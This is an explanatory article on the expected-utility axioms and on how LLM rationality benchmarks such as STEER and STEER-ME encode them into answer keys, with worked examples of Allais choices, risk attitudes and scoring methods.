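# Testing whether AI agents choose consistently, and against which standard of rationality

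## What do the expected-utility axioms require of an agent?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s. They showed that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions, the von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) axioms, chooses as if it were maximising the average of a quantity called utility. Economists developed the theory for people and firms, but researchers now also apply it to AI agents, especially large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that answer prompts and that developers can set up to act as agents. Testing whether such an agent chooses rationally requires a rule for telling rational choices from irrational ones, and most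 tests take that rule from von Neumann and Morgenstern.

An AI agent might have to choose home insurance for its user. One plan costs $600 a year and pays for any damage in full. Another costs $400, but the owner has to pay the first $5,000 of any damage. If there is a 2% chance of serious damage during the year (once at most, and costing more than $5,000), the cheaper plan costs an average of $500, which is $400 plus 2% of $5,000. An agent that goes by average cost takes that plan. A cautious owner might well prefer full coverage and think an extra $100 a year on average is a fair price for never facing a $5,000 bill.

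The prices and probabilities alone do not determine which choice is rational. A tester who marks the full plan as an error is applying the rule that the plan with the lowest average cost is the rational choice, and a tester who accepts either plan is applying a looser rule. These rules are normative standards, which concern how agents ought to choose rather than how they do choose. Expected utility has been used both as a norm and as a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that classical economists often used it to describe what people do. If people choose differently, the description is wrong, but whether the norm is also wrong is a separate and much more disputed question.

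### Preferences, lotteries and utility

The theory starts from an agent's preferences, where A ≽ B means that the agent regards A as at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent, written A ~ B, when both hold. Someone testing an AI agent usually has only its choices as evidence, and infers A ≽ B when the agent picks A when B was also available. Some economists think a preference is just a disposition to choose in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choice.

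A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Both insurance plans are lotteries, and so is a sure thing, which has a single outcome with probability 1. An outcome can itself be a lottery. The expression pL + (1 − p)M stands for the lottery that yields L with probability p and M otherwise.

The expected value of a lottery is the average of its money payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A coin toss for $2 million or nothing has an expected value of $1 million. Most people would still rather have $1 million for certain, as *Preferences and Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, points out, so expected value is a poor guide to what they want. Expected utility replaces each sum of money (or any other outcome, a holiday or a broken leg) with a number u(x) for how good the outcome is by the agent's own lights,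 and averages those numbers:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Ranking outcomes from worst to best is not enough to give them utilities that can be meaningfully averaged. Suppose two outcomes have utilities 2 and 4, two others have 0 and 5, and the numbers represent only the order. A lottery with an even chance of either of the first two outcomes has an average utility of 3, and the same lottery over the other two has an average of 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the four outcomes but raises the second average to 5, so the second lottery now ranks above the first. For averages to be meaningful, the numbers must also represent how far apart the outcomes are. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, following an idea that Frank Ramsey had sketched in 1926, derived these distances from the agent's preferences between lotteries.

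### The four axioms

The axioms are conditions on ≽ over all lotteries formed from a finite set of outcomes. Their wording varies slightly between sources, and the versions here are close to those in Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians.

Completeness requires that, for any lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. An agent that books travel meets this condition if, for any two itineraries, such as a cheap one with a night on a bus and an expensive one with a direct flight, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, every agent satisfies completeness, since it has to pick something. EJT objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent, and that adding a small bonus to one option reveals the difference. Someone indifferent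 between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gains an eleventh, but someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. EJT calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

Transitivity requires that if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. A diner who likes soup at least as much as salad, and salad at least as much as bread, must like soup at least as much as bread. The usual defence of the axiom is the money pump, in which an agent with circular preferences finds each trade in a series acceptable but ends up with a sure loss. Doubts about the axiom tend to come from options that differ in several respects. A buyer might compare the first and second of three cars on speed, the second and third on safety, and the first and third on looks,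 and end up with circular preferences despite having a reason for each one.

Continuity requires that if L ≻ M ≻ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ~ M for some probability p strictly between 0 and 1. If a commuter prefers a lift home to the bus, and the bus to walking in the rain, there must be some chance of a lift, with the walk as the alternative, that is exactly as good to the commuter as the certain bus. This rules out an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

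The independence axiom requires that L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every p above 0 and up to 1. In other words, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Suppose a traveller prefers the train to the bus for a trip on Friday, then hears of a 30% chance of a general strike, which would keep her at home with a full refund whichever ticket she holds. She should still buy the train ticket, because her choice of ticket only matters if there is no strike, and in that case she prefers the train.

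Of the four axioms, independence is the one that makes an agent's ranking of lotteries linear in the probabilities, which is what makes a utility an *expected* utility. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* compares it to Euclid's fifth postulate. Without it, an agent can still have an orderly ranking, but that ranking need not be linear. Mongin's historical study *The Allais paradox* (2019) records that von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 appendix set out their axioms without an explicit independence condition, and that other economists made it explicit over the following years.

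The notation usually builds in a further assumption, that a 50% chance of getting a ticket with a 20% chance of winning is the same lottery as a 10% chance of winning. Mongin calls this the principle of compound lotteries and stresses that agents may be unable or unwilling to treat the two as the same. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists it as a separate axiom, nicknamed "no fun in gambling". An agent that enjoys the suspense of a two-stage draw violates it, unless the description of the outcome includes the suspense.

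### The theorem and its proof

The vNM theorem ties these conditions to expected utility. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that for all lotteries L and M

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

An agent that satisfies the axioms behaves, in Levine's phrase, "as if" it were maximising expected utility. It does not need to calculate expected utilities, and a language model that writes out the calculation every time can still violate the axioms if its choices are inconsistent with one another.

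The proof compares every outcome with a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. (If the agent finds all outcomes equally good, u can be any constant.) Independence implies that, between two such lotteries, the agent prefers the one with the larger chance of the best outcome. For example, a lottery with an 80% chance of the best outcome and one with a 50% chance share a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. They differ only in the remaining 30%, which goes to the best outcome in the first lottery and to the worst in the second. By independence, the shared part doesn't affect the agent's preference, so it prefers the first lottery.

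For any outcome x between the best and the worst, continuity implies that some mix of those two is exactly as good as x, and the previous step implies that there is only one such mix. Let u(x) be the chance of the best outcome in that mix, so that the best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

Let a lottery L have outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. We can replace each outcome with the matching mix of the best and worst outcomes, and by independence the agent is indifferent to each replacement. The only prizes left are then the best and worst outcomes, so the principle of compound lotteries reduces the result to a simple lottery. Its chance of the best outcome is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), which is EU(L). The agent is therefore indifferent between L and an EU(L) chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. By transitivity, the agent ranks any two lotteries by these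 chances and prefers the one with the larger chance.

The converse, that an agent who maximizes expected utility satisfies the axioms, is easier to prove. Independence, for example, holds because the expected utility of a mixture of lotteries is the weighted average of their expected utilities, so mixing the same lottery in the same proportion into both options cannot reverse the agent's preference between them.

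The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. Any function au + c with a positive a represents the same preferences through its expected value, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in their zero point and the size of a degree. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff fit these preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5. Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on both scales. The second scale does not imply that Cardiff is five times as good as Amsterdam, and neither scale can be used to compare this traveller's enjoyment of Cardiff with someone else's.

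### Building a utility function from three answers

The proof also shows how to measure an agent's utilities. For the sums $0, $200, $500, $800 and $1,000, we can set u($0) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, then ask the agent what chance of $1,000, with nothing otherwise, would be exactly as good as $200 for certain. We repeat the question for $500 and $800. Each answer is the agent's utility for that sum. The table compares the answers of a cautious agent with those of an agent that judges gambles by their expected value in dollars.

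| Sum for certain | Cautious agent | Expected-value agent |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| $500 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| $800 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Both agents now choose between two lotteries. The first pays $800 or nothing, and the second pays $500 or $200, with each outcome having probability one half. For the cautious agent, the first has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46 and the second has 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.575. It must choose the second, although the second pays less on average ($350 against $400). For the expected-value agent, the expected utilities are 0.40 and 0.35, so it must choose the first.

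The axioms allow either choice on its own, but the cautious agent would violate them by giving those three answers and then choosing the $800 gamble. Because the axioms constrain how choices fit together, a tester who sees only the last choice, and knows nothing else about the agent, cannot mark it right or wrong.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in which people's choices fail to fit together. He presented it around the time of a conference on risk in Paris in 1952, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. The usual modern version is in dollars and consists of two separate choices. The first is between A and B:

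- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million, and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between C and D:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A over B and D over C. In the first choice, they don't want to risk a certain fortune for a slightly higher average payoff. In the second, they will probably win nothing either way, so a prize five times as large seems worth a one-percentage-point lower chance of winning.

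No utility function allows this pair of choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B means

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

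The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. No degree of risk aversion removes the contradiction, because the algebra does not depend on the shape of u.

Independence is the axiom at fault, and a draw from 100 numbered tickets makes it easy to see why.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| B | nothing | $5M | $1M |
| C | $1M | $1M | nothing |
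| D | nothing | $5M | nothing |

In the last column, A matches B, and C matches D. Without that column, A is the same as C, and B is the same as D. Mongin formalizes this with an auxiliary lottery, K, that gives a 10/11 chance of the big prize and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A is an 11% chance of $1 million mixed with an 89% chance of $1 million. B is an 11% chance of K mixed with the same 89% chance of $1 million. C and D are the same two mixtures with "nothing" in the 89% slot. By independence, both choices depend only on whether the agent prefers $1 million for certain to K, but its two choices imply opposite preferences.

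An agent can choose A and C, or B and D, without violating the axioms. If nothing has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, an agent that maximizes expected utility chooses A and C when its utility for $1 million is above 10/11, and B and D when it is below. So neither choosing A over B nor choosing D over C violates the axioms on its own.

Mongin shows that Allais offered the paradox as a normative argument, about the "rational man" rather than the "real man". Allais thought that prudent people who understand probability choose A and D, and concluded that the axiom was at fault. Several later theories of rational choice permit choosing A and D. Later economists, however, mostly read the paradox as evidence that expected utility describes people badly.

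### Independence and menu independence

The word "independence" also has a second use, which is easy to confuse with the axiom. Menu independence requires that adding an option to a menu not change the preference between the options already there. A shopper who picks a $300 laptop over a $500 one, but switches to the $500 one when a $900 model is added, violates menu independence. The switch has no bearing on the vNM axiom, because the third laptop was added to the menu, not mixed into a lottery with the other two.

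Conversely, an agent can be menu-independent and still violate the independence axiom. Suppose that it ranks the four Allais lotteries, from best to worst, as A, B, D, C, and always takes the highest-ranked lottery on offer. Adding a new option never changes its preference between two existing ones, but it chooses A over B and D over C, which violates independence.

Expected-utility theory assumes menu independence in its setup, before the axioms. The theorem concerns a single relation ≽ that compares two lotteries at a time, regardless of what else is on the menu. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome defends a related view. He holds that the surroundings of a choice belong in the description of an option if they change what the option is like for the agent, and otherwise should not change how desirable it is.

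This confusion also appears in tests of AI agents. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of economic rationality for LLMs, includes two elements called independence, one for plain options and one for lotteries. It defines both as keeping the same preference when a third alternative is introduced. Those definitions describe menu independence, and the agent that ranks the Allais lotteries in the order A, B, D, C would satisfy them while violating the vNM axiom. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that fits the axiom. One prompt offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with a 33% chance of $10 added to each, and the test checks whether the common part reverses the model's original preference.

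### What the theorem leaves open

The axioms don't restrict an agent's goals. An agent that wants its user's house to burn down can satisfy all four as easily as one that wants the house to be safe. The goals also don't have to look sensible to others. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes Chris, who badly wants a $30 toy, would also like a $20 one, and has little other use for money. With $29, Chris will gladly bet on a coin toss that wins $1 or loses $9. The bet loses $4 on average, but winning lets Chris buy the better toy, and losing still leaves enough for the cheaper one.

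The axioms also leave the attitude to risk open, because they don't fix how utility grows with money. In the example of the two insurance plans, suppose the owner's utility is the logarithm of the savings left at the end of the year, a common way to model caution. An owner with $6,000 does better with full cover, because under the cheaper plan a $5,000 bill on top of the premium would leave only $600. An owner with $20,000 and the same utility function does better with the cheaper plan. An owner who goes by expected value takes the cheaper plan at any level of savings. All three satisfy the axioms. But the theory can represent caution only through the curve of the utility function, and no curve can represent the kind of caution shown in the Allais choices.

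Someone who makes the Allais choices may reply that the table describes the outcomes wrongly. Getting nothing in B after turning down a certain million brings a regret that getting nothing in D does not, so it is a different and worse outcome. Let u(0 with regret) be its utility. Preferring A to B now requires 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0 with regret), while preferring D to C still requires 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1). Both can be true if u(0 with regret) is low enough, so the contradiction disappears. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* observes, the same move works on any violation, so no pattern of choice can fail the test if an agent may redescribe outcomes freely. The axioms do not specify which differences between outcomes count, so someone has to decide that beforehand.

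The vNM theorem also takes probabilities as given, as in a lottery with numbered tickets. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has at best some weather statistics, and has to judge how far they apply to that day. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases. From a longer list of axioms he derived both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities, which can be read as the agent's degrees of belief. For instance, an agent that would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails reveals that it thinks heads more likely. Expected utility computed with the agent's own probabilities is called subjective expected utility (SEU). The axioms require only that these beliefs be consistent with one another, so a homeowner who is certain that the house cannot burn can refuse all fire insurance and still satisfy them.

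Finally, the axioms constrain only how an agent's preferences at one time relate to each other. Those preferences can be about outcomes that stretch over years, such as a stream of income. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes any further pattern in how the agent weighs earlier against later payments, such as discounting the future at a constant rate, as structure "over and above" what the axioms impose. The axioms also don't connect one day's preferences to the next day's. An agent choosing insurance might rank full cover first on Monday and the cheaper plan first on Tuesday, having learned nothing overnight, and its preferences could satisfy all four axioms on each day.

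## How does a benchmark turn the axioms into correct answers?

The axioms allow either option in most single choices, so a tester needs something more than the axioms to mark one choice right or wrong. An answer-key test marks each choice against an answer fixed in advance. STEER, the 2024 benchmark by Raman and colleagues, is a large test of this kind.

Transitivity alone doesn't determine whether anyone should prefer tennis to swimming, so the benchmark's example question supplies two other preferences. The model is to imagine that it would rather play tennis than run, and would rather run than swim. Preferring tennis to swimming is then the only answer consistent with transitivity. Other questions supply the utilities of the outcomes, or a goal such as the highest expected salary. When a question supplies none of these, the correct answer depends on an assumption about what the agent wants.

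Supplying the preferences also makes the question a test of deduction. A model can answer the tennis question correctly and still have circular preferences when it makes its own choices. A coherence test could detect that, because it compares an agent's choices with one another.

### Writing and checking the questions

Raman and colleagues divided economic rationality into 64 "elements", each an ability that a test can measure, and grouped them into four settings. The simplest covers foundations such as arithmetic, probability and logic. The next covers decisions by a single agent, including the axioms, attitudes to risk and well-known human biases. The third covers games between several agents, and the fourth covers decisions on behalf of a group, such as choosing a voting rule or an auction.

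They wrote questions for 49 of the 64 elements. For each element they prepared several templates by hand, each with instructions on what makes a good question and a model example. They then gave the templates to GPT-4 Turbo, at the time one of OpenAI's strongest models, which drafted most of the questions. One template tests for the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing a project because of what it has already cost. It describes a factory whose projected value has fallen, with blanks for the old projection, the money spent so far, the new projection and the cost of finishing. GPT-4 Turbo turned this into a story about a software project that a competitor had overtaken, with the same blanks. This produced 24,500 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one correct option.

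The templates differ in subject matter, from job offers to medical devices, and in difficulty. Raman and colleagues gave each template a grade level, as in school, though they call the exact grades "somewhat arbitrary". Arithmetic questions are in grades 1 and 2, and questions about Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) are in grades 8 to 11. Within an element, a higher grade may just mean more possible outcomes to weigh.

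After a program had removed badly formatted questions, two people checked a random 10% of the rest (2,450 questions) to see whether each was well written and captured the element it was meant to test. They judged 98.5% valid. The lowest rate for any element was 97%, for the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. This kind of check can't establish that a rational agent must avoid, for example, risk aversion.

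### Scores and report cards

The simplest score is exact-match accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Random guessing does better on questions with fewer options, so Raman and colleagues also calculate a normalized accuracy:

normalized accuracy = (exact-match accuracy − guessing accuracy) / guessing accuracy

With two options, guessing is right half the time, so a perfect model scores 1, a guesser scores 0, and a model that is always wrong scores −1. Raman and colleagues interpret the score as the share of the gap between guessing and perfect answers that a model has closed. This interpretation is correct only for two options. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, and a perfect model would score 3. A model that is right 40% of the time scores 0.6, although it has closed only a fifth of the gap (15 of 75 percentage points).

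The user decides how to combine the scores into a "STEER report card". A hospital might look only at single-agent decisions in medicine, and a bank might want the model's worst score in any subject area. A social scientist who wants LLMs to stand in for human subjects can reward a model for showing human biases. These settings determine which questions count and how to read the results, but they don't change the correct answers. A user who wants a cautious financial agent can drop the questions on risk aversion, but none of the settings Raman and colleagues describe would let that user enter a cautious utility function and get a new set of correct answers.

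### The standard behind the key

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much to demand of a rational agent, and they resolve this by always aligning the correct answers with the vNM axioms, which they say "imply freedom from cognitive biases, hence e.g. time consistency and reference independence". Time consistency means carrying out an earlier plan if the agent has learned nothing relevant since making it. Reference independence means ranking options by their final outcomes for the agent, regardless of the starting point they are compared with. Whether the axioms imply either property is a separate question.

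They also recognize that the axioms sometimes allow several answers. They may then assume that utility is linear in money, so every extra dollar is worth the same to the agent however many it already has. An agent with this utility function is risk-neutral, meaning it values a gamble at its expected value. In the home insurance example, this assumption makes the cheaper plan correct for every owner.

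Raman and colleagues chose this standard because it gave them "an easily understood reference point" for presenting the elements and the results. They do not claim that these answers are right in every circumstance. That is a reasonable purpose for a benchmark, but an answer marked wrong in STEER is sometimes only a departure from risk neutrality.

### What each answer assumes

Raman and colleagues define 18 single-agent elements and give an example question for nearly all of them, but no answers. For each element, the table gives the answer that the definition implies for the example and the premises it depends on. Three rows cover two elements each, one for plain options and one for lotteries. Where an element consists of avoiding a bias, the table names only the bias.

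| Element | Answer that fits the definition | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (two elements) | Either option, or indifference | Completeness, which does not single out one option |
| Transitivity (two elements) | Tennis over swimming, given tennis over running and running over swimming | Transitivity |
| Independence (two elements) | The same phone as before, after a third phone appears | Menu independence |
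| Sunk cost fallacy | Abandon a project that needs $800,000 more and would bring in $700,000 | More money is better, and nothing else is at stake |
| Endowment effect | Swap a hat for a wallet, having earlier refused to swap a wallet for a hat | Reference independence and unchanged tastes |
| Time inconsistency | $10 in 15 days over $20 in 16 days, given $10 today over $20 tomorrow | Stationarity |
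| Computing expected utility | 29, for a 40% chance of utility 50 and a 60% chance of utility 15 | Arithmetic |
| Maximizing expected utility | A job paying about $77,972 on average over one paying a fixed $75,972 | The stated goal of the highest expected salary, or linear utility if the question states no goal |
| Risk aversion | A 50% chance of $25,000 over $10,000 for certain | Linear utility for money |
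| Risk seeking | A treatment with expected utility 44.8 over one with 24.6 | The vNM axioms and the stated utilities |
| Loss aversion | The card game with the higher average payoff | Linear utility for money |
| Gambler's fallacy | Tails is no more likely after five heads | Probability theory |
| Certainty effect | The $30 option both times, or the $45 option both times | The independence axiom and the principle of compound lotteries |
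| Reflection effect | The same attitude to risk for gains and for losses | A utility curve that bends the same way for both |
| Ambiguity aversion | Bets that fit a single estimate of the unknown probability | Subjective expected utility |

Few of these answers follow from the vNM axioms alone. The answers for transitivity do, and so does the answer for the certainty effect if we count the principle of compound lotteries as part of the theory. The answer for risk seeking also follows once the question states the utilities. Most of the others need a premise about money, time, beliefs or the menu.

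The two elements named "independence" are defined as menu independence, not the vNM axiom, and their examples match those definitions. In the example with plain options, the agent chooses between phone A (quality 90, $1,000) and phone B (quality 100, $1,250), then learns of phone C (quality 80, $1,100). Phone C is worse than phone A and costs more, so it gives no reason to switch between A and B. The example with lotteries adds a 67% chance of sun at a beach to a menu that already includes an 80% chance.

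STEER tests the vNM independence axiom under the name "certainty effect". The agent first chooses between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $45, then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The second pair offers a 25% chance of getting each option in the first pair and a 75% chance of getting nothing, so the 80% chance of $45 becomes 20%. By independence, an agent that takes the certain $30 must also take the 25% chance of $30. Taking the certain $30 and then the 20% chance of $45 violates the axiom in the same way as the Allais choices. A report card therefore lists a model's score for this axiom among the cognitive biases, not under "independence".

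**Attitudes to risk.** In the risk aversion example, an investor can have $10,000 for certain or a 50% chance of $25,000. The gamble is worth $12,500 on average, so linear utility makes it the correct choice. Suppose instead that an AI agent is investing for someone whose utility is the logarithm of their savings S. The certain $10,000 is better for that person when

(S + 10,000)² > S(S + 25,000),

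which holds whenever S is below $20,000. An agent that takes the certain sum for a client with $5,000 and the gamble for a client with $50,000 would serve both well and satisfy the axioms. By STEER's standard its first choice is wrong.

The risk seeking example avoids this problem. It gives utilities instead of sums of money, with 56 or 0 for one treatment and 124 or −18 for the other. If these are vNM utilities, they already include the agent's attitude to risk, so an agent that accepts the numbers and still chooses the treatment with the lower expected utility violates the axioms.

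The loss aversion example has a different weakness, which is that loss-averse and risk-neutral agents give the same answer. One card game costs $5 to enter, then pays $10 or takes a further $5 with equal chances, for an average loss of $2.50. The other costs $10 and pays $15 with a 40% chance or $3 with a 60% chance, for an average loss of $2.20. A risk-neutral agent, which has linear utility, prefers the second game. So does a loss-averse agent that counts every dollar lost as two, because it values the games at −$7.50 and −$6.40. If the $5 loss in the first game just means losing the entry fee, both agents prefer the first game.

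**Gains and losses.** People often prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average, but prefer a gamble to a sure loss, a pattern called the reflection effect. STEER's example offers $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $100, and then a certain loss of $50 or a 50% chance of losing $100. The element treats taking the sure gain and then gambling on the loss as inconsistent, but the axioms allow it. For example, an agent could assign utilities of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 to losing $100, losing $50, no change, gaining $50 and gaining $100. The sure gain is then worth 8 against 7.5 for the gamble, and the sure loss is worth 2 against 2.5. Linear utility also allows this pattern, because the two options in each pair have the same expected value and a risk-neutral agent can pick either. STEER's answer needs a further premise, that an agent who is cautious about gains should also be cautious about losses.

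**Beliefs.** Someone who thinks a fair coin is more likely to land tails after five heads has made an error about probability, whatever their preferences are. The vNM axioms do not cover this error because they take the probabilities as given.

Ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones, also falls outside the vNM theorem. The example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet on black is not a lottery in the vNM sense because the probability of drawing black is unknown, so the answer needs subjective expected utility.

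STEER's explanation of this example also contains a mistake. Raman and colleagues call it inconsistent to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black while preferring a bet on "not black" to a bet on "not red". The first preference implies a belief that there are fewer than 30 black balls. So does the second, because "not red" wins on 60 balls and "not black" wins on 90 minus the number of black balls. The two preferences are therefore consistent. The inconsistent pair, which is also the typical ambiguity-averse one, is preferring red to black and "not red" to "not black". Any generated questions that repeat the mistake would penalize consistent agents.

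Only one of STEER's single-agent elements concerns choice over time. In its example question, the agent has already chosen $10 today over $20 tomorrow, and must now choose between $10 in 15 days and $20 in 16 days. This tests stationarity, which is keeping the same preference between two dated rewards when both are delayed equally. It doesn't test time consistency, because the agent never has to decide whether to carry out an earlier plan. Raman and colleagues don't say whether this element is among the 49 with questions. Their preprint omits it from the list of single-agent elements, along with completeness, risk aversion and risk seeking, but keeps the example questions in the appendix. STEER therefore offers little evidence about whether a model sticks to its plans, even though time consistency is one of the two properties Raman and colleagues name when explaining their standard.

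### Scores of the 2023 models

Raman and colleagues ran the benchmark on 14 LLMs from 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 63.6% of answers correct and a normalized accuracy of 0.33. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed with 61.7% and 0.31. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did not reliably beat guessing. Two models can be far apart on one measure and close on the other. Llama-2 70b, a model from Meta, got only 41.7% of answers right, 20 percentage points below GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its normalized accuracy of 0.29 was almost the same.

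Scores fell at higher grade levels. GPT-4 Turbo closed about three quarters of the gap between guessing and perfect answers on the foundations, and about half of it in grades 3 and 4. From grade 9 on, it did no better than guessing. It scored −0.12, slightly worse than chance, on questions that gave the opponent's move and required the best reply.

Some of the largest changes came from asking a model to explain its reasoning before or while answering. GPT-4 Turbo was the best model of its day, but without an explanation it was close to guessing on the certainty effect, the one element that tests the independence axiom. With an explanation, its normalized accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.51 on the certainty effect and from 0.39 to 0.87 on the reflection effect.

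The gain on the certainty effect may have come from calculating expected values rather than from respecting independence, since a model that writes out its reasoning is likely to do that calculation. In the example, the expected values are $36 against $30 in the first choice and $9 against $7.50 in the second, so a model that follows them takes the $45 option both times and passes by becoming risk-neutral. A cautious model that took the $30 option both times would be just as consistent, but it would pass only if the test counted both patterns as correct.

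### STEER-ME and stated utility functions

*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to the parts of microeconomics where no single buyer or seller can affect prices. Its 58 elements cover topics such as consumer demand, labour supply, production and taxes. People again wrote the first templates, and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rewrote them for new subjects and points of view. A program then filled in random numbers and calculated the correct answer. This makes arithmetic errors less likely, but the program's formula still contains assumptions about what the people in the question want.

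The questions on spending over time show how much a formula can assume. The consumer chooses how much to spend in each period, c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, so as to maximize

u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …

Each further period of delay multiplies utility by the same factor β, a pattern called exponential discounting. The vNM axioms don't require it, and a separate element in STEER-ME tests the ability to apply it. The utility function is u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a larger γ means a stronger aversion to risk and to uneven spending. If savings earn interest at rate r, the best plan satisfies

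cₜ₊₁ = [β(1 + r)]^(1/γ) cₜ.

For example, if β = 0.95, the interest rate is 10% and γ = 2, then β(1 + r) is 1.045 and its square root is about 1.022, so the consumer should increase spending by about 2.2% per period. If utility were linear, the same consumer should spend nothing until the last period, because every dollar saved gains 4.5% in discounted value per period.

The linear utility that fixes many answers in STEER thus gives wrong answers here. Raman and colleagues examined the models' mistakes and found that GPT-4o had used a formula suited to linear utility 42.7% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, 11.0% of the time, even though the questions specified a risk-averse consumer. Firms in the same benchmark can be risk-neutral. In one example, the owner of a wallet company must decide how much to invest when tomorrow's price is uncertain, and the answer marked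 correct maximizes expected discounted profit.

A benchmark can use different utility functions for different questions without contradicting itself. When a question states the utility function, a model that ignores it gets the task wrong, and the tester doesn't have to claim that everyone should have that function. An AI agent working for a client has a similar task, since it must act on the client's attitude to risk rather than a default one.

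STEER-ME's normalized accuracy gives one point for a right answer and subtracts 1/(n − 1) for a wrong one, where n is the number of options. For any n, the average score is the share of the gap between random guessing and perfect accuracy that the model closes, so a model that is right 40% of the time on four-option questions scores 0.2. Raman and colleagues also adjusted for responses that aren't among the listed options, which can make a model look worse than guessing.

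They tested 27 models. The most accurate was o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, although they tested it on only 13 elements. No other model was consistently ahead of the rest. GPT-4o had helped write the questions, which might have given it an advantage, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate three elements from scratch. The scores did not change significantly.

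The models got some questions right by using the answer options. On questions about maximizing profit, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to try each option in the profit formula and pick the best instead of working out the optimum. When Raman and colleagues hid the options until the model had finished reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, where guessing would score 25%. When they removed the options, none of the models they tested, which did not include o1-preview, got more than 10% right. Outside a test, an agent deciding how much to invest is rarely given a list of options that includes the correct amount.

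### A benchmark with several standards

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader set of tests, drawn from psychology, cognitive science, decision-making research, economics, game theory and the study of group behaviour. It scores each test by its own field's idea of rationality. In psychology, a model scores higher if its questionnaire answers describe it as reflecting on its thoughts or enjoying hard thinking. The cognitive science tests include logic problems with correct answers. The economics tests use utility maximization as the standard and check for overconfidence, loss aversion, the sunk cost fallacy and other biases.

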